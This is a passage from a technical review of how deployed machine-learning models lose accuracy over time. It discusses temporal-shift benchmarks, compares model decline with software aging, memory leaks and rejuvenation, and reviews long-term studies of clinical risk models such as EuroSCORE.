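| 2022 | 76% | 82% | 0.93 |
| 2023 | 72% | 84% | 0.86 |
| 2024 | 66% | 88% | 0.75 |

By 2022 the old model has lost 14 points, but only 6 of them, its gap to the fresh model, come from being out of date. By 2024 that gap accounts for 22 of the 24 points lost. The stability horizon is two years with a threshold of 0.9 and at least four years with a threshold of 0.6, because the ratio never falls that low.

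Iovine and colleagues found a real case of this in the yearbook portraits. Around 1970, one of their models was about 99% accurate on its own period and 77% accurate on the years that followed, yet the ratio of its accuracy to that of fresh models was about 90%. Fresh models must therefore have averaged about 86% on those later years. Roughly 13 of the 22 lost points came from harder portraits and 9 from the model being out of date.

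Holzinger and Colletti's results support this reading. Their large convolutional network, trained each time on portraits through the test year, scored 97% for 1944, 86% for 1978 and 93% for 2012. Portraits from the late 1970s seem to have been hard to classify even for an up-to-date model, which also explains why models trained through 1978 did better on the easier portraits that came later.

Iovine and colleagues also tested models that identify land use in satellite images. For a network they updated with each year's data in turn, the stability horizon averaged 5.1 years after updating stopped. However, they had set the threshold at 60% of a fresh model's accuracy, which was itself only about 32%, so an old model could count as stable while identifying about one image in five correctly. Over the following years, the old models averaged 76% of a fresh model's accuracy. The researchers followed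 each model for only six years, and models from four of the ten starting years were still stable then, so the true average horizon at this threshold could be longer.

A 60% threshold would be even weaker for a task with two equally common classes. A model that guessed at random would be right half the time, so it would pass whenever the fresh model's accuracy was 83% or lower. Subtracting chance accuracy from both accuracies before dividing would fix this.

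The ratio also depends on how good the fresh model is. A fresh model trained on only one year of data may be a poor standard, which would make the old model look better than it should. The ratio only compares the old model with a new one, and users may need to know more than that. A misdiagnosed patient is no better off if a new model would have made the same mistake, so the old model's own score still matters.

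### What Wild-Time showed

Both the portraits and the satellite images come from a benchmark that shaped much of the research on this subject. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled six tasks from five datasets and trained models on the earlier years to test them on the later ones. As a check on difficulty, they also trained models on data from all years and tested them on the same later period. These are their results for ordinary training:

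| Task | Earlier period | Later period | Later period, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| News categories | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Subject of research papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

On five of the six tasks, training on all years recovered most of the loss. This is evidence that harder cases did not cause the decline on those tasks, although the recovery would be overstated if any of the later training cases were also in the test set. On the sixth task, readmission, training on later years did not help at all, so an out-of-date model cannot explain the 12-point fall.

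The abstract of *Wild-Time* gives an average drop of 20%, but the six drops in the table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the starting score. Neither figure measures how common degradation is, because Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance fell substantially. They left out a precipitation classification task because they saw no clear gap between models trained on earlier months (46.1% accuracy) and models trained on all months (47.6%).

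The measured loss also depends on the choice of test. *Wild-Time* takes its research papers from the same server as Holzinger and Colletti's study, but its models had to choose among 172 categories from the title alone, and they lost 8 points of accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti kept only seven categories and supplied the abstract as well, and most of their models lost about 3 points of AUROC. Accuracy and AUROC are not directly comparable, but changes in vocabulary have more chances to cause mistakes when there are more categories.

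Later work has revised two conclusions drawn from the benchmark, the first of which concerns the portraits. Yao and colleagues used a single cutoff, 1970, just before the portraits became harder, and tested models on all the years up to 2013. When Iovine and colleagues averaged over many cutoffs and tested a limited number of years after each, models trained in the ordinary way lost only about 3 points of accuracy, from 94.7% to 91.8%.

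The second is that none of the 13 training methods in the benchmark was consistently more robust than ordinary training. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2025) improved many of those methods on the portraits by giving past examples different weights. *Temporal Generalization* found that no way of averaging or extrapolating a model's past parameters reliably beat using the latest version. But *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) introduced a method that explicitly models change over time and came first in nine of ten tests on real data. On the portraits, it made 20.5% to 37.8% fewer errors than the best alternative. The models in these tests were already pretrained, so pretraining had not removed the problem.

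### What benchmarks leave out

A good objection to the benchmark results is that research datasets are tidier than deployments. Vela and colleagues required data with no gaps, and Yao and colleagues excluded sudden shifts. For this reason, Yao and colleagues rejected a dataset for predicting how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On that dataset, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.36 for models trained on earlier years, compared with 0.72 for models trained on all years. Excluding such cases makes sense for studying gradual change, but it removes some of the worst failures.

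A change in how data are recorded can also degrade a model, even when the world has not changed. In the lung cancer registry examined in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, a new coding scheme had replaced the old one by 1988, and models trained under the old scheme showed a large drop in AUROC although the disease had not suddenly changed. Yousef and colleagues advise pathology laboratories to assess the effect of any change in scanner, staining, workflow or software.

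Companies also reuse models for purposes their developers did not plan for, and then forget about them. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) describes a review of models at the travel company Booking.com. When the company launched flight reservations, it reused an existing model that recommended departure airports, and reviewers later found gaps in the model's monitoring, testing and ownership. They also examined systems in use that had no scheduled retraining. These systems had beaten simple baselines when they were new, but in most cases a simple baseline now did about as well, and the reviewers concluded that the systems had degraded. The evidence is useful because it comes from real deployments, but nobody was regularly updating these systems, and losing a lead over a baseline doesn't show how far performance fell.

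A small average loss can also hide a large loss for some groups. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. If the whole difference came from a group making up 5% of patients, accuracy in that group would have fallen from 85% to 45%.

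Their method looks for such groups and separates two causes. Let Z₀(x) and Z₁(x) be the model's average error on input x before and after the shift, and let E₀ and E₁ be averages over the old and new inputs. For any group A,

change in error = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A].

The method splits a group's performance loss into the effect of covariate shift within the group and the effect of a change in outcomes for the same inputs. The user sets a minimum group size and a tolerable loss, and the method tests whether any group of at least that size has lost more than the tolerable amount. A model can fail this test even if it passes a check of its overall performance.

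### How to measure the extent of degradation

To find out how common degradation is, researchers would need to sample at random from a list of deployed models. The list should include models that their owners have since withdrawn, because otherwise the worst failures would be missing. Vela and colleagues, Yao and colleagues, and Holzinger and Colletti all started from datasets instead, so their results don't show what share of deployed models decline.

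For each model, the researchers would keep a frozen copy and save its inputs exactly as they arrived, including faulty ones. They would collect true outcomes for a random sample of cases, since operators often follow up only the cases that a model flags. At regular intervals they would train a fresh model with the same method and a similar amount of data, and test it and the frozen copy on the same cases. They would need to measure both discrimination and calibration, and to do so separately for groups chosen in advance.

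With about 100 independent deployments and a definition of degradation fixed beforehand, researchers could estimate the share of models that degrade to within about 10 percentage points. Evidence so far suggests rates differ greatly between tasks, so each field would need its own sample.

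## The case that learned systems age as software does

People who hold the third view see a trained model as one more piece of software, so they don't find it unusual for a model to get worse while its weights stay the same. Ordinary programs don't wear out either, but their owners have always had to adapt, repair and eventually replace them. On this view, whoever runs a model should plan for maintenance as other software owners do.

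The comparison is hard to assess because software engineers use "aging" for two different things. In product aging, a program loses value over the years because nobody changes it, or because people change it badly. In runtime aging, a running program slows down or fails after hours or weeks because errors or unreleased memory have built up. Restarting the program can fix runtime aging, but a product that has fallen behind its users' needs requires changes to the program itself.

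### How an unchanged program loses value

Parnas began *Software Aging* (1994), a talk to software engineers, with an objection he expected from some of them. They would say that software is a mathematical product, so a program that is correct today will still be correct in 100 years. The same objection could be made about the classifier in the cat door. Parnas called it "true but not really relevant", because companies were putting more and more effort into supporting their old programs.

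He described two causes. The first, "lack of movement", affects programs that nobody updates. His first product, from 1960, would still have done its job perfectly in 1994 if he could have found a Bendix computer to run it on, but nobody would have used it. Its users had been willing to hand in decks of punched cards and wait hours or days for a result, but by 1994 people expected menus and an instant response. Customers with an outdated program switch to a newer one once the benefits outweigh the cost of retraining staff and converting data.

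The second cause is "ignorant surgery". The designer of a program usually has a simple concept in mind, and anyone who knows the concept can find the parts that a change will affect. Later programmers often don't know it, so their changes break the original rules, and maintainers then have to know both the rules and the exceptions. The people who make these changes never understand the program, and after many such changes the original designers no longer understand it either.

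The damage then leads to more damage. Adding new code is easier than modifying old code that nobody understands, so the program grows, sometimes tenfold or a hundredfold within several years. A change that once affected one or two places now affects many. Parnas reported that in some early systems each correction introduced, on average, more than one new error, so attempts to lower the failure rate raised it. He had also heard of older products with more than 2,000 known bugs awaiting repair.

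His main preventive measure was information hiding. The designer estimates which things are likely to change, such as the type of terminal, and confines the code that depends on each one to a small part of the program. He also recommended precise documentation and design reviews, but still thought aging was inevitable. Designers can predict future changes only roughly, so over the years some changes will violate the original assumptions. Documentation will never be perfect, and reviewers will miss some problems that the designers also missed.

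Parnas made a good argument that no design can rule out aging, but he relied on professional experience, offered no measurements, and gave no rate of aging. He also limited the claim to successful products, because he thought the only programs people never change are the ones too bad to use.

He explicitly did not count memory leaks, in which a program fails to release memory it no longer needs, as aging. Under the heading "Kidney failure", he wrote that people often confuse the resulting slowdown with aging. It is usually a design fault that can appear at any age, although bad changes can also cause it. It is easier to cure than aging, because a separate process can clean up the memory, like dialysis, or a programmer can remove the problem completely by correcting the faulty routine.

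### Lehman's laws

Manny Lehman and Laszlo Belady had reached similar conclusions earlier. From 1974 they formulated "laws of software evolution", which eventually numbered eight. *Detection, Classification and Prevalence of Self-Admitted Aging Debt* (2025) summarises the first law as the need to continually adapt a program or it will degrade, and the second as the increase in a program's complexity as it evolves. The first law corresponds to lack of movement, and the second resembles ignorant surgery, except that complexity can grow even when the programmers know what they are doing.

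Lehman applied the laws only to programs that serve some activity in the world, such as payroll or air traffic control. Their success depends on what people need at the time, and using the programs can change those needs. He excluded programs that implement an exact specification, such as a solver for a defined mathematical puzzle, which are correct as long as they meet the specification.

Most early studies supported the laws, but *Opportunities and Challenges Applying Functional Data Analysis* notes that they mainly examined closed-source software, often only one system or a few. Open-source projects later gave researchers many more histories to examine. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), a study of the encryption library OpenSSL, reports that several studies have found that three of the laws hold for most but not all open-source projects.

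*Research trends in structural software complexity* (2016) describes two results that seem to contradict the law of increasing complexity, under which complexity increases "unless work is done to maintain or reduce it". A redesign of the Mozilla web browser reduced its coupling, the degree to which its parts depend on one another, and coupling stayed low as the browser grew. A study of 108 fairly small open-source projects also found that complexity need not increase with size. The Mozilla result is weaker evidence against the law than it seems, because a redesign is such work. But the exception also makes the law hard to refute, since a defender can explain any case where complexity doesn't rise by assuming that someone worked to prevent it.

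The evidence for the law of smooth growth is weaker. *Information-Theoretic Detection of Unusual Source Code Changes* (2025) tracked the entropy of open-source code, a measure of its information content. Almost all the projects grew, but in bursts. Entropy sometimes stayed nearly flat over 200 successive changes, and at other times doubled within 50 changes and then dropped by 10 to 50%. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed about forty years of research and found that controversial studies about the laws' validity were still common.

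None of these measurements tests the first law directly, although it is the law most relevant to a frozen model. They come from the histories of programs that people kept changing, which cannot show how well the original version would have continued to serve its users. To test that, someone would have to keep an old copy in use and compare it with the maintained one, much as researchers compare a frozen model with a freshly trained one.

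Bad changes have attracted far more research. *Architectural Degradation* (Ahmad, Su and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 publications on how programs drift from their intended design. It catalogs 357 metrics and 395 approaches to repair, and concludes that researchers have become good at detecting the problem but have made less progress in linking detection to an effective remedy.

### Restarting a program before it fails

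Reliability engineers came to use "software aging" for the kind of fault that *Software Aging* had excluded. In *Software rejuvenation*, Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995) proposed treating it by stopping an application gracefully and immediately restarting it in a clean internal state. For a server that should run indefinitely, they suggested doing this regularly at the least busy time of day.

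Restarting a program leaves the underlying fault in place, but operators often have no better choice, as Dohi, Goseva-Popstojanova and Trivedi explain in *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* (2000). Operators may not have the source code, and nobody can test a complex program completely. Most software failures are also transient, disappearing when someone retries the operation in slightly different conditions, which makes the cause hard to find. The paper's examples of runtime aging include telephone billing programs that crashed or hung and the Patriot missile system, in which accumulated errors led to a fatal failure.

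The model in *Software rejuvenation* has four states. A newly started process is robust. After a while it becomes failure-prone, meaning it still works but may now fail. It then either fails and needs repair, or enters the fourth state, rejuvenation, when the operator restarts it in time. Repair and restart both return the process to the robust state.

Suppose a process takes an average of 240 hours to become failure-prone and, if left alone, another 720 to fail. Repairing a failure takes 30 minutes and costs 5,000 an hour, because customers lose service without warning. A planned restart takes 10 minutes and costs 500 an hour. The long-run cost per hour is the average cost of a cycle divided by its average length.

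| | Never restart | Restart as soon as the process is failure-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a cycle | 960.5 hours | 240.2 hours |
| Cost of a cycle | 2,500 | 83 |
| Cost per hour | 2.60 | 0.35 |
| Failures per year | 9.1 | 0 |
| Restarts per year | 0 | 36.5 |
| Downtime per year | 4.6 hours | 6.1 hours |

Prompt restarts cut the cost by 87% even though they increase total downtime. The saving comes entirely from replacing expensive unplanned interruptions with cheaper planned ones. If an hour of restarting also cost 5,000, prompt restarts would cost 3.47 an hour and the operator would do better to wait for failures.

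The example assumes that the operator knows when the process has become failure-prone and restarts it immediately. If the operator waits instead, let p be the probability that the process fails during the wait. When the risk of failure in the failure-prone state is constant, the formulas of Dohi and colleagues give

cost per hour = (2,500p + 83(1 − p)) / (240 + 720p + 0.5p + 0.17(1 − p)).

The cost is 0.35 when p = 0 and 2.60 when p = 1. After a wait of 72 hours, p is about 0.095 and the cost has already risen to 1.01. The numerator and denominator are both linear in p, so the ratio must either rise throughout or fall throughout. The best policy under a constant risk is therefore to restart at once or never.

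The best time to restart changes if the risk of failure starts low and keeps rising. In one of Dohi and colleagues' examples, the average times to the failure-prone state and to failure match those above if their time unit is an hour, but a repair takes 0.6 hours and a restart 0.3. It is then best to wait about 64 hours before restarting, at a cost of 0.55 an hour compared with 0.62 for restarting at once.

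All this depends on the process accumulating something harmful. *A workload-based analysis of software aging, and rejuvenation* proves, for a mathematical model of a system under load, that the failure rate settles at a constant level if no resources leak and rises as leaks accumulate. Without accumulation, a freshly restarted process is soon as likely to fail as one that has been running for a month.

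Software can age slowly even under heavy load. In *Analysis of Software Aging in a Web Server* (2006), Grottke, Li and colleagues ran the Apache web server for 25 days at 400 requests a second, slightly above its capacity of about 390, to speed up any aging. The response time rose by an average of 0.06 milliseconds an hour, or roughly 37 milliseconds over the whole run. The use of swap space (disk space that stands in for memory) also grew, but it dropped sharply every Sunday at about four in the morning, when the operating system archived the server's log files. This routine made Apache stop and replace all its worker processes, which gave the server an unintended weekly restart.

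### Servers that run language models

Language models need the same kind of long-running software. A serving program loads the weights into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), accepts requests, schedules them and returns the generated text. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) tested whether this software ages. They ran the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in six set-ups for 36 hours each and tracked about 34 indicators.

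Their three main set-ups were vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, running alone with its newer engine; vLLM's older engine inside Triton, a more general server made by NVIDIA; and a plain server that handled one request at a time. They set the load at 85% of the highest rate each could sustain. Three further runs varied the engine, the surrounding server or the load. This is how fast the memory private to each serving process grew, with an extrapolation to 30 days:

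| Set-up | Growth per hour | Growth in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM alone, newer engine | 1.8 KB | 1.3 MB |
| vLLM alone, older engine | 13 KB | 9 MB |
| vLLM in Triton, newer engine | 5.9 KB | 4 MB |
| vLLM in Triton, older engine | 157 KB | 113 MB |
| Plain server, heavy load | 31 KB | 22 MB |
| Plain server, light load | 103 KB | 74 MB |

Even the fastest of these leaks would take about nine months to fill a gigabyte. Users would have noticed almost nothing, because response times, output speed and the share of dropped requests stayed essentially level. Only the set-up running vLLM by itself slowed measurably. Its typical response time rose by about 2% over the 36 hours, while its output speed improved slightly.

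The plain server leaked more under a light load than a heavy one, which suggests that its leak depends more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. In the worst set-up, memory use stayed flat for long periods and then jumped by several megabytes, while in the other vLLM set-ups it rose gradually. Cotroneo and Cukic think the jumps are the pattern most likely to lead to unlimited growth over longer runs, but they didn't trace the cause.

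All six set-ups used the same weights, and the GPU memory that holds them showed no significant trend, so the leaks must come from the software around the model. Cotroneo and Cukic also rule out the code that performs the model's calculations, but this is less certain because the plain server lacks the special memory management that vLLM uses for those calculations.

The evidence for the leaks is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the set-ups. Each set-up had only one run, and the comparison between vLLM's two engines involved three different releases of vLLM. Even within single runs, the 95% confidence intervals were 0.7 to 23.8 KB an hour for vLLM alone, 21 to 88 for the plain server and 33 to 228 for Triton with the older engine. The plain server's interval overlaps both others, so among these three, only the difference between vLLM alone and Triton with the older engine is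 clear.

### Programs written by language models

Language models also write programs, and two experiments have tested how those programs behave during long runs. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) used Bolt, a language-model tool, to generate four JavaScript web applications: an image converter, a credit-card password manager, a process monitor and a service that checks whether other services are online. Over 50 hours of constant requests, memory use on the server rose in all four cases, by 2 to 38 MB an hour.

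Response times rose for the image converter and the process monitor and fell for the other two. The paper's text gives the image converter's increase as 770 milliseconds an hour, but its table gives 0.77. The lower figure must be right, because the average response time over the whole run was only 2.6 seconds.

*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, covered the same four tasks in JavaScript written by Bolt, Python by ChatGPT and Rust by Gemini. Memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12 applications over 48 hours, by 1.3 to 4.4 MB an hour. Seven of them also responded more slowly and handled fewer requests per second.

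They then inspected the code for possible causes. The Python password manager kept a growing list of phone and card numbers, with no way to delete them. The JavaScript image converter could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed. Faults like these matched the measured decline well in five applications. But the Rust process monitor got worse on all three measures, and they found no fault in it that would make resources accumulate.

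Both experiments measured the memory of the whole server, so the operating system or background programs may account for part of the growth. A control run with the server idle would show how much. Cotroneo and Cukic warn that each memory reading is almost identical to the one before it, so ordinary trend tests produce significant results too easily. They corrected for this, but both experiments on generated applications are described as using the ordinary test.

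Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues also ran three human-written Python programs that did similar jobs. Memory use grew faster in all three than in the generated versions, by 8.2 MB an hour compared with 3.7 for the image converter, 3.3 compared with 2.3 for the process monitor, and 5.0 compared with 2.8 for the availability checker. The programs differed in design, so this is not a fair comparison of people and language models, but it suggests that generated code ages in much the same way as other code. That is to be expected, because a generated application is ordinary software. It contains no trained model, so its aging is not evidence about whether models degrade.

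### Two tests for telling the kinds of decline apart

A deployed model always runs with ordinary software, so its operator may face every kind of aging at once. The server can leak memory while a faulty change damages the code that prepares the inputs and the model becomes outdated as the world changes. When performance drops, two tests help separate these problems. One is to restart the system and test it on current cases. The other is to leave it running and test it on cases it handled well when it was new.

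| | Today's cases, after a restart | The original cases, without a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of movement | Users are as dissatisfied as before | As correct as ever |
| Ignorant surgery | No improvement | Some now fail because of faulty changes |
| Runtime aging | As good as new, for a while | Slow, or failing |
| Degraded model | No improvement | As accurate as at deployment |

A degraded model resembles software that ages through lack of movement, meaning that it isn't updated as the world around it changes. The model's parameters stay fixed, so they match the world less and less. A leaking program, by contrast, has a fault in the state of its running process, and a badly modified program has a fault in its code.

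In the four-state model of rejuvenation, a restart is worthwhile because it returns the process to the robust state. Restarting a degraded machine-learning model reloads the same weights and does not reverse the changes in the world, so the system stays failure-prone. In the worked example, the operator would spend 83 on each restart without preventing any failures.

Even in ordinary software, a restart clears only what the program holds in memory. The JavaScript and Python versions of the generated availability checker kept the records that could grow without limit in a database, where they would survive a restart. An AI agent with persistent memory could have the same problem.

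Retraining a model is the closest equivalent to software rejuvenation. But a restart returns software to a state that has already worked, while retraining produces a new model that no one has used yet. Retraining also needs data on recent outcomes and careful testing, and it may not restore the old performance.

### Where the likeness breaks down

Parnas's program from 1960 still did exactly what he had designed it to do, but it lost its value through lack of movement, because users had come to want something else. Users of a pneumonia detector still want correct diagnoses, but after a harmful distribution shift they get fewer of them, so the detector's original function has degraded.

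A conventional program usually has a specification, a statement of what it should do that people can check separately from the program. The developers of a pneumonia detector cannot write down which patterns of pixels mean pneumonia, so they supply examples instead. Those examples come from a particular period, and developers cannot tell from them alone which patterns will last.

Some ordinary programs fail in a way that is closer to model degradation. A payroll program with last year's tax rates will calculate the wrong pay, although neither its code nor what the employees want from it has changed. In machine-learning terms this is concept drift, because the same salary now calls for a different deduction. But the tax authority publishes the new rates, so a programmer can correct them and test the result. When the relation between symptoms and disease changes, someone has to estimate the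 new relation from fresh cases, because there is no published source for it.

Lehman's distinction also applies here. The climate emulators that lost little accuracy on later years had something close to a specification, since anyone with enough computing time can check their answers by running the original simulation. The Stack Exchange classifier that dropped below chance depended entirely on people's habits. These cases fit the idea that models degrade less when what they imitate stays fixed, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

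Information hiding also works less well for models. A good programmer keeps a payroll program's tax rates in one table, so that changing them doesn't require changes to the rest of the code. A neural network usually spreads what it has learned about a subject over many weights, and each weight affects answers on many subjects. Retraining to fix one kind of error can therefore change answers that were already right.

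There are partial exceptions. An operator can correct for pure label shift without changing the weights, and developers can retrain only a network's last layer. The whole model can also be a module in a larger program, which makes it easy to replace, but this modularity does little to contain its errors because the model fails silently.

Models differ most from ordinary software in the second half of product aging, harm from changes. A frozen model isn't changed, so ignorant surgery cannot explain its decline. Even regular retraining need not cause the build-up that Parnas described. A programmer who modifies old code inherits every earlier patch, while a team that retrains a model from random starting weights inherits only the data and the training code. His description is closer to what happens when a team keeps adjusting the existing weights. It also applies to the code that collects and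 prepares the data, where shortcuts can accumulate as technical debt, meaning future maintenance work. On the other hand, he thought it took many bad changes before nobody understood a program, whereas nobody can read the design of a large neural network from its weights even when it is new.

Model degradation most resembles aging through lack of movement. It has little in common with ignorant surgery, and runtime aging affects the server but not the model's weights. Unlike a neglected program, a model gets worse at its original function, and its decline can reverse without any work. The flight-delay errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, for example, and the yearbook portraits became easier after 1978. By contrast, users accustomed to instant responses are unlikely to return to punched cards, and a steady memory leak continues until someone restarts the program.

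*Software Aging* argues that people cannot foresee every change a product will need. This applies equally to the choice of training data, so owners have good reason to plan for a model's replacement before they deploy it. But even if degradation is inevitable, the argument can't be used to predict whether a model will need replacing after three months or ten years.

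## What years of hospital records show

Medicine is one of the few fields in which researchers can follow the same model for ten years. Many clinical risk models are published formulas, and hospitals often use one for years without changing it. Patient records are dated and usually show whether a patient died or developed a particular complication. Anyone with access to the records can apply the formula to each year's patients and compare its predictions with what happened. Some countries collect such data nationally. *Rethinking Preoperative Risk Evaluation* (2026) notes that Austria requires the use of one risk score as part of its registry of heart operations.

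Archived records include test results that arrived hours after a live system would have made its prediction, so running a model on them can miss failures caused by late or missing data.

### A decade of heart operations

EuroSCORE, introduced in 1999, estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery from facts such as age, other illnesses and the type of operation. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average predicted risk was 5.6%, or 1.4 times the actual rate. By the end, 2.8% died, but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, or 2.7 times the actual rate. AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 and showed no systematic decline.

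Predicted and actual deaths diverged for two reasons. Patients were older on average and more had recently had a heart attack, so the formula gave them higher risks. Meanwhile, surgery, anaesthesia and aftercare improved, so patients with the same characteristics became less likely to die. The first change is covariate shift and the second is concept drift. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.37, so patients with a given score were about half as likely to die at the end of the decade as at the beginning. The two changes may be linked, because surgeons may have become more willing to operate on frail patients as care improved.

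*Cardiac surgery in older patients* continues the British series to 2016 for two age groups. Among patients aged 80 or over, the average EuroSCORE prediction rose only from 14.2% to 15.0% while deaths fell from 8.9% to 4.4%, so nearly all of the growth in the error came from better survival. Among those aged 70 to 79, predictions rose from 7.9% to 10.6% while deaths fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

A revised model, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, checked it against 103,404 operations in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. It overestimated deaths in every quarter, and the ratio of actual to predicted deaths ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. With about 100 deaths a quarter, chance alone can move the ratio by 20% in either direction. The error did not grow substantially over the seven years, even though the share of operations that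 were planned in advance fell from 75% to 54%. EuroSCORE II is therefore not an example of degradation, because it was about as badly calibrated for Dutch patients at the start as at the end. A single check in 2019 would have found the error but could not have shown whether it had grown over time.

### Why risk estimates usually fail before rankings

The other classic series concerns acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models from admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years of patients. The models ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the beginning, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but they increasingly overstated the risk as the share of patients who developed the condition fell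 from 7.7% to 6.2%.

If nothing else had changed, that fall would have made the average prediction at most 24% too high (7.7 divided by 6.2), and less than that for models that separate patients well. Davis and colleagues also found that the strength of the associations between risk factors and kidney injury changed as the differences between the models grew. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

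Davis's 2017 thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, repeated the comparison for death within 30 days of admission. All the models again kept their ranking ability and lost calibration, but this time a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. The difference is therefore not simply between regression and machine learning. Flexible models do not always age better, either. In some of the cancer registries described earlier, they stopped outperforming logistic regression once the training data were about four years old.

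Calibration tends to fail first for a mathematical reason. If better care halves every patient's odds of dying, all the predictions become too high but their order stays the same, so AUROC hardly changes. Ranking gets worse only if the relative importance of the risk factors changes or patients become harder to tell apart. Medical progress often helps many kinds of patients at once, and a change in how staff record a diagnosis can affect all of them. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination, both over time and between places.

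The pattern also appears outside hospitals. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) follows a model of severe tooth loss that was trained on a large US health survey in 2016 and then left unchanged. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen from 0.864 to 0.850, and its ratio of actual to predicted cases from 1.01 to 0.79. When the same model was applied to a different national survey, the ratio was 1.35. Switching surveys therefore caused a larger error than eight years of aging, and in the opposite direction.

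AUROC can also fall when patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank, even if the relation between risk factors and outcome stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of 104 models of heart disease whose median AUROC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in new data from clinical trials. About a third of the loss occurred because the trial participants were more alike. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) reports a modest fall in AUROC for a model of death after surgery. The same effect may explain part of that fall, because the original data included outpatients but the live test covered only inpatients.

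### Six models in two German hospitals

The older series tracked fairly simple formulas. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. They trained separate models for kidney injury, delirium and sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) at a community hospital (M) and a specialist heart and diabetes centre (H). The training data ended in 2017 at M and 2018 at H, and the tests ran through 2021. The table gives percentages for the first and last test years, with AUROC multiplied by 100.

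| Model | AUROC | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury, M | 90.5 → 90.7 | 14.6 → 17.6 | 22.4 → 26.6 |
| Delirium, M | 97.6 → 96.2 | 2.2 → 2.6 | 10.8 → 15.4 |
| Sepsis, M | 96.3 → 95.6 | 1.7 → 1.7 | 11.9 → 17.2 |
| Kidney injury, H | 90.8 → 91.4 | 25.2 → 25.6 | 32.7 → 32.8 |
| Delirium, H | 94.7 → 93.6 | 3.3 → 2.9 | 20.6 → 20.5 |
| Sepsis, H | 97.4 → 98.4 | 3.7 → 3.9 | 12.8 → 12.8 |

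Three of the six models ranked patients slightly better at the end and three slightly worse, and none of the differences between years was statistically significant. Calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis at M and slightly for sepsis at H, but not for kidney injury. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues also found no significant change in the models' clinical benefit from year to year.

A non-significant difference may mean that performance was stable or that the test had too few cases to detect a change. For kidney injury at Hospital M, the evidence of stability is good. AUROC rose by 0.9 points from 2020 to 2021 (p = 0.24), which implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 2.4. Delirium is much rarer, and with about 15,000 patients a year, the hospital would have had 300 to 400 cases annually. With that many cases, the interval for the 1.4-point fall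 in delirium AUROC runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 0.5.

Even the measured fall is larger than it looks, because the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order rose by about half, from about 2.5% to 3.8%. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues tested only for differences. To show that a model is stable, researchers should decide in advance how large a fall would matter, and then show that the confidence interval excludes a fall that large.

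The researchers suspect that the calibration shifts came from the way the hospitals recorded outcomes. The kidney-injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, whereas the delirium and sepsis labels came from billing-style diagnosis codes assigned at discharge, and coding habits change. The researchers ruled out smaller datasets and rarer outcomes as explanations, because neither shrinking the kidney-injury data nor making cases rarer produced a shift. A laboratory definition removes one source of drift, but calibration can still worsen if care or patients change.

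The study's main weakness is that it used archived records. It also scored each model at the end of the patient's stay, because the diagnosis codes did not show when a condition began. By then the record contains far more information than a doctor would have when an early warning is useful. In the team's earlier comparison, its models' average AUROC at discharge was only 0.6 points lower in live use than on archived data, so the gap may be small for these models.

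Several of the researchers worked for Dedalus, which sells hospital software, and were testing models they had developed themselves. That gave them an interest in finding that the models were stable, although they also published the rising alert rates, which count against the models.

### Four systems in live use

*Validation is not enough* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, based on four systems that a large healthcare organisation was using on patients. System A predicted transfer to intensive care, B predicted sepsis, C supported diagnosis in specialist clinics, and D used CT and MRI measurements to predict bad outcomes within 30 days. The follow-up lasted 18 to 24 months and covered 68,000 to 1.24 million predictions per system. Nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds during that time.

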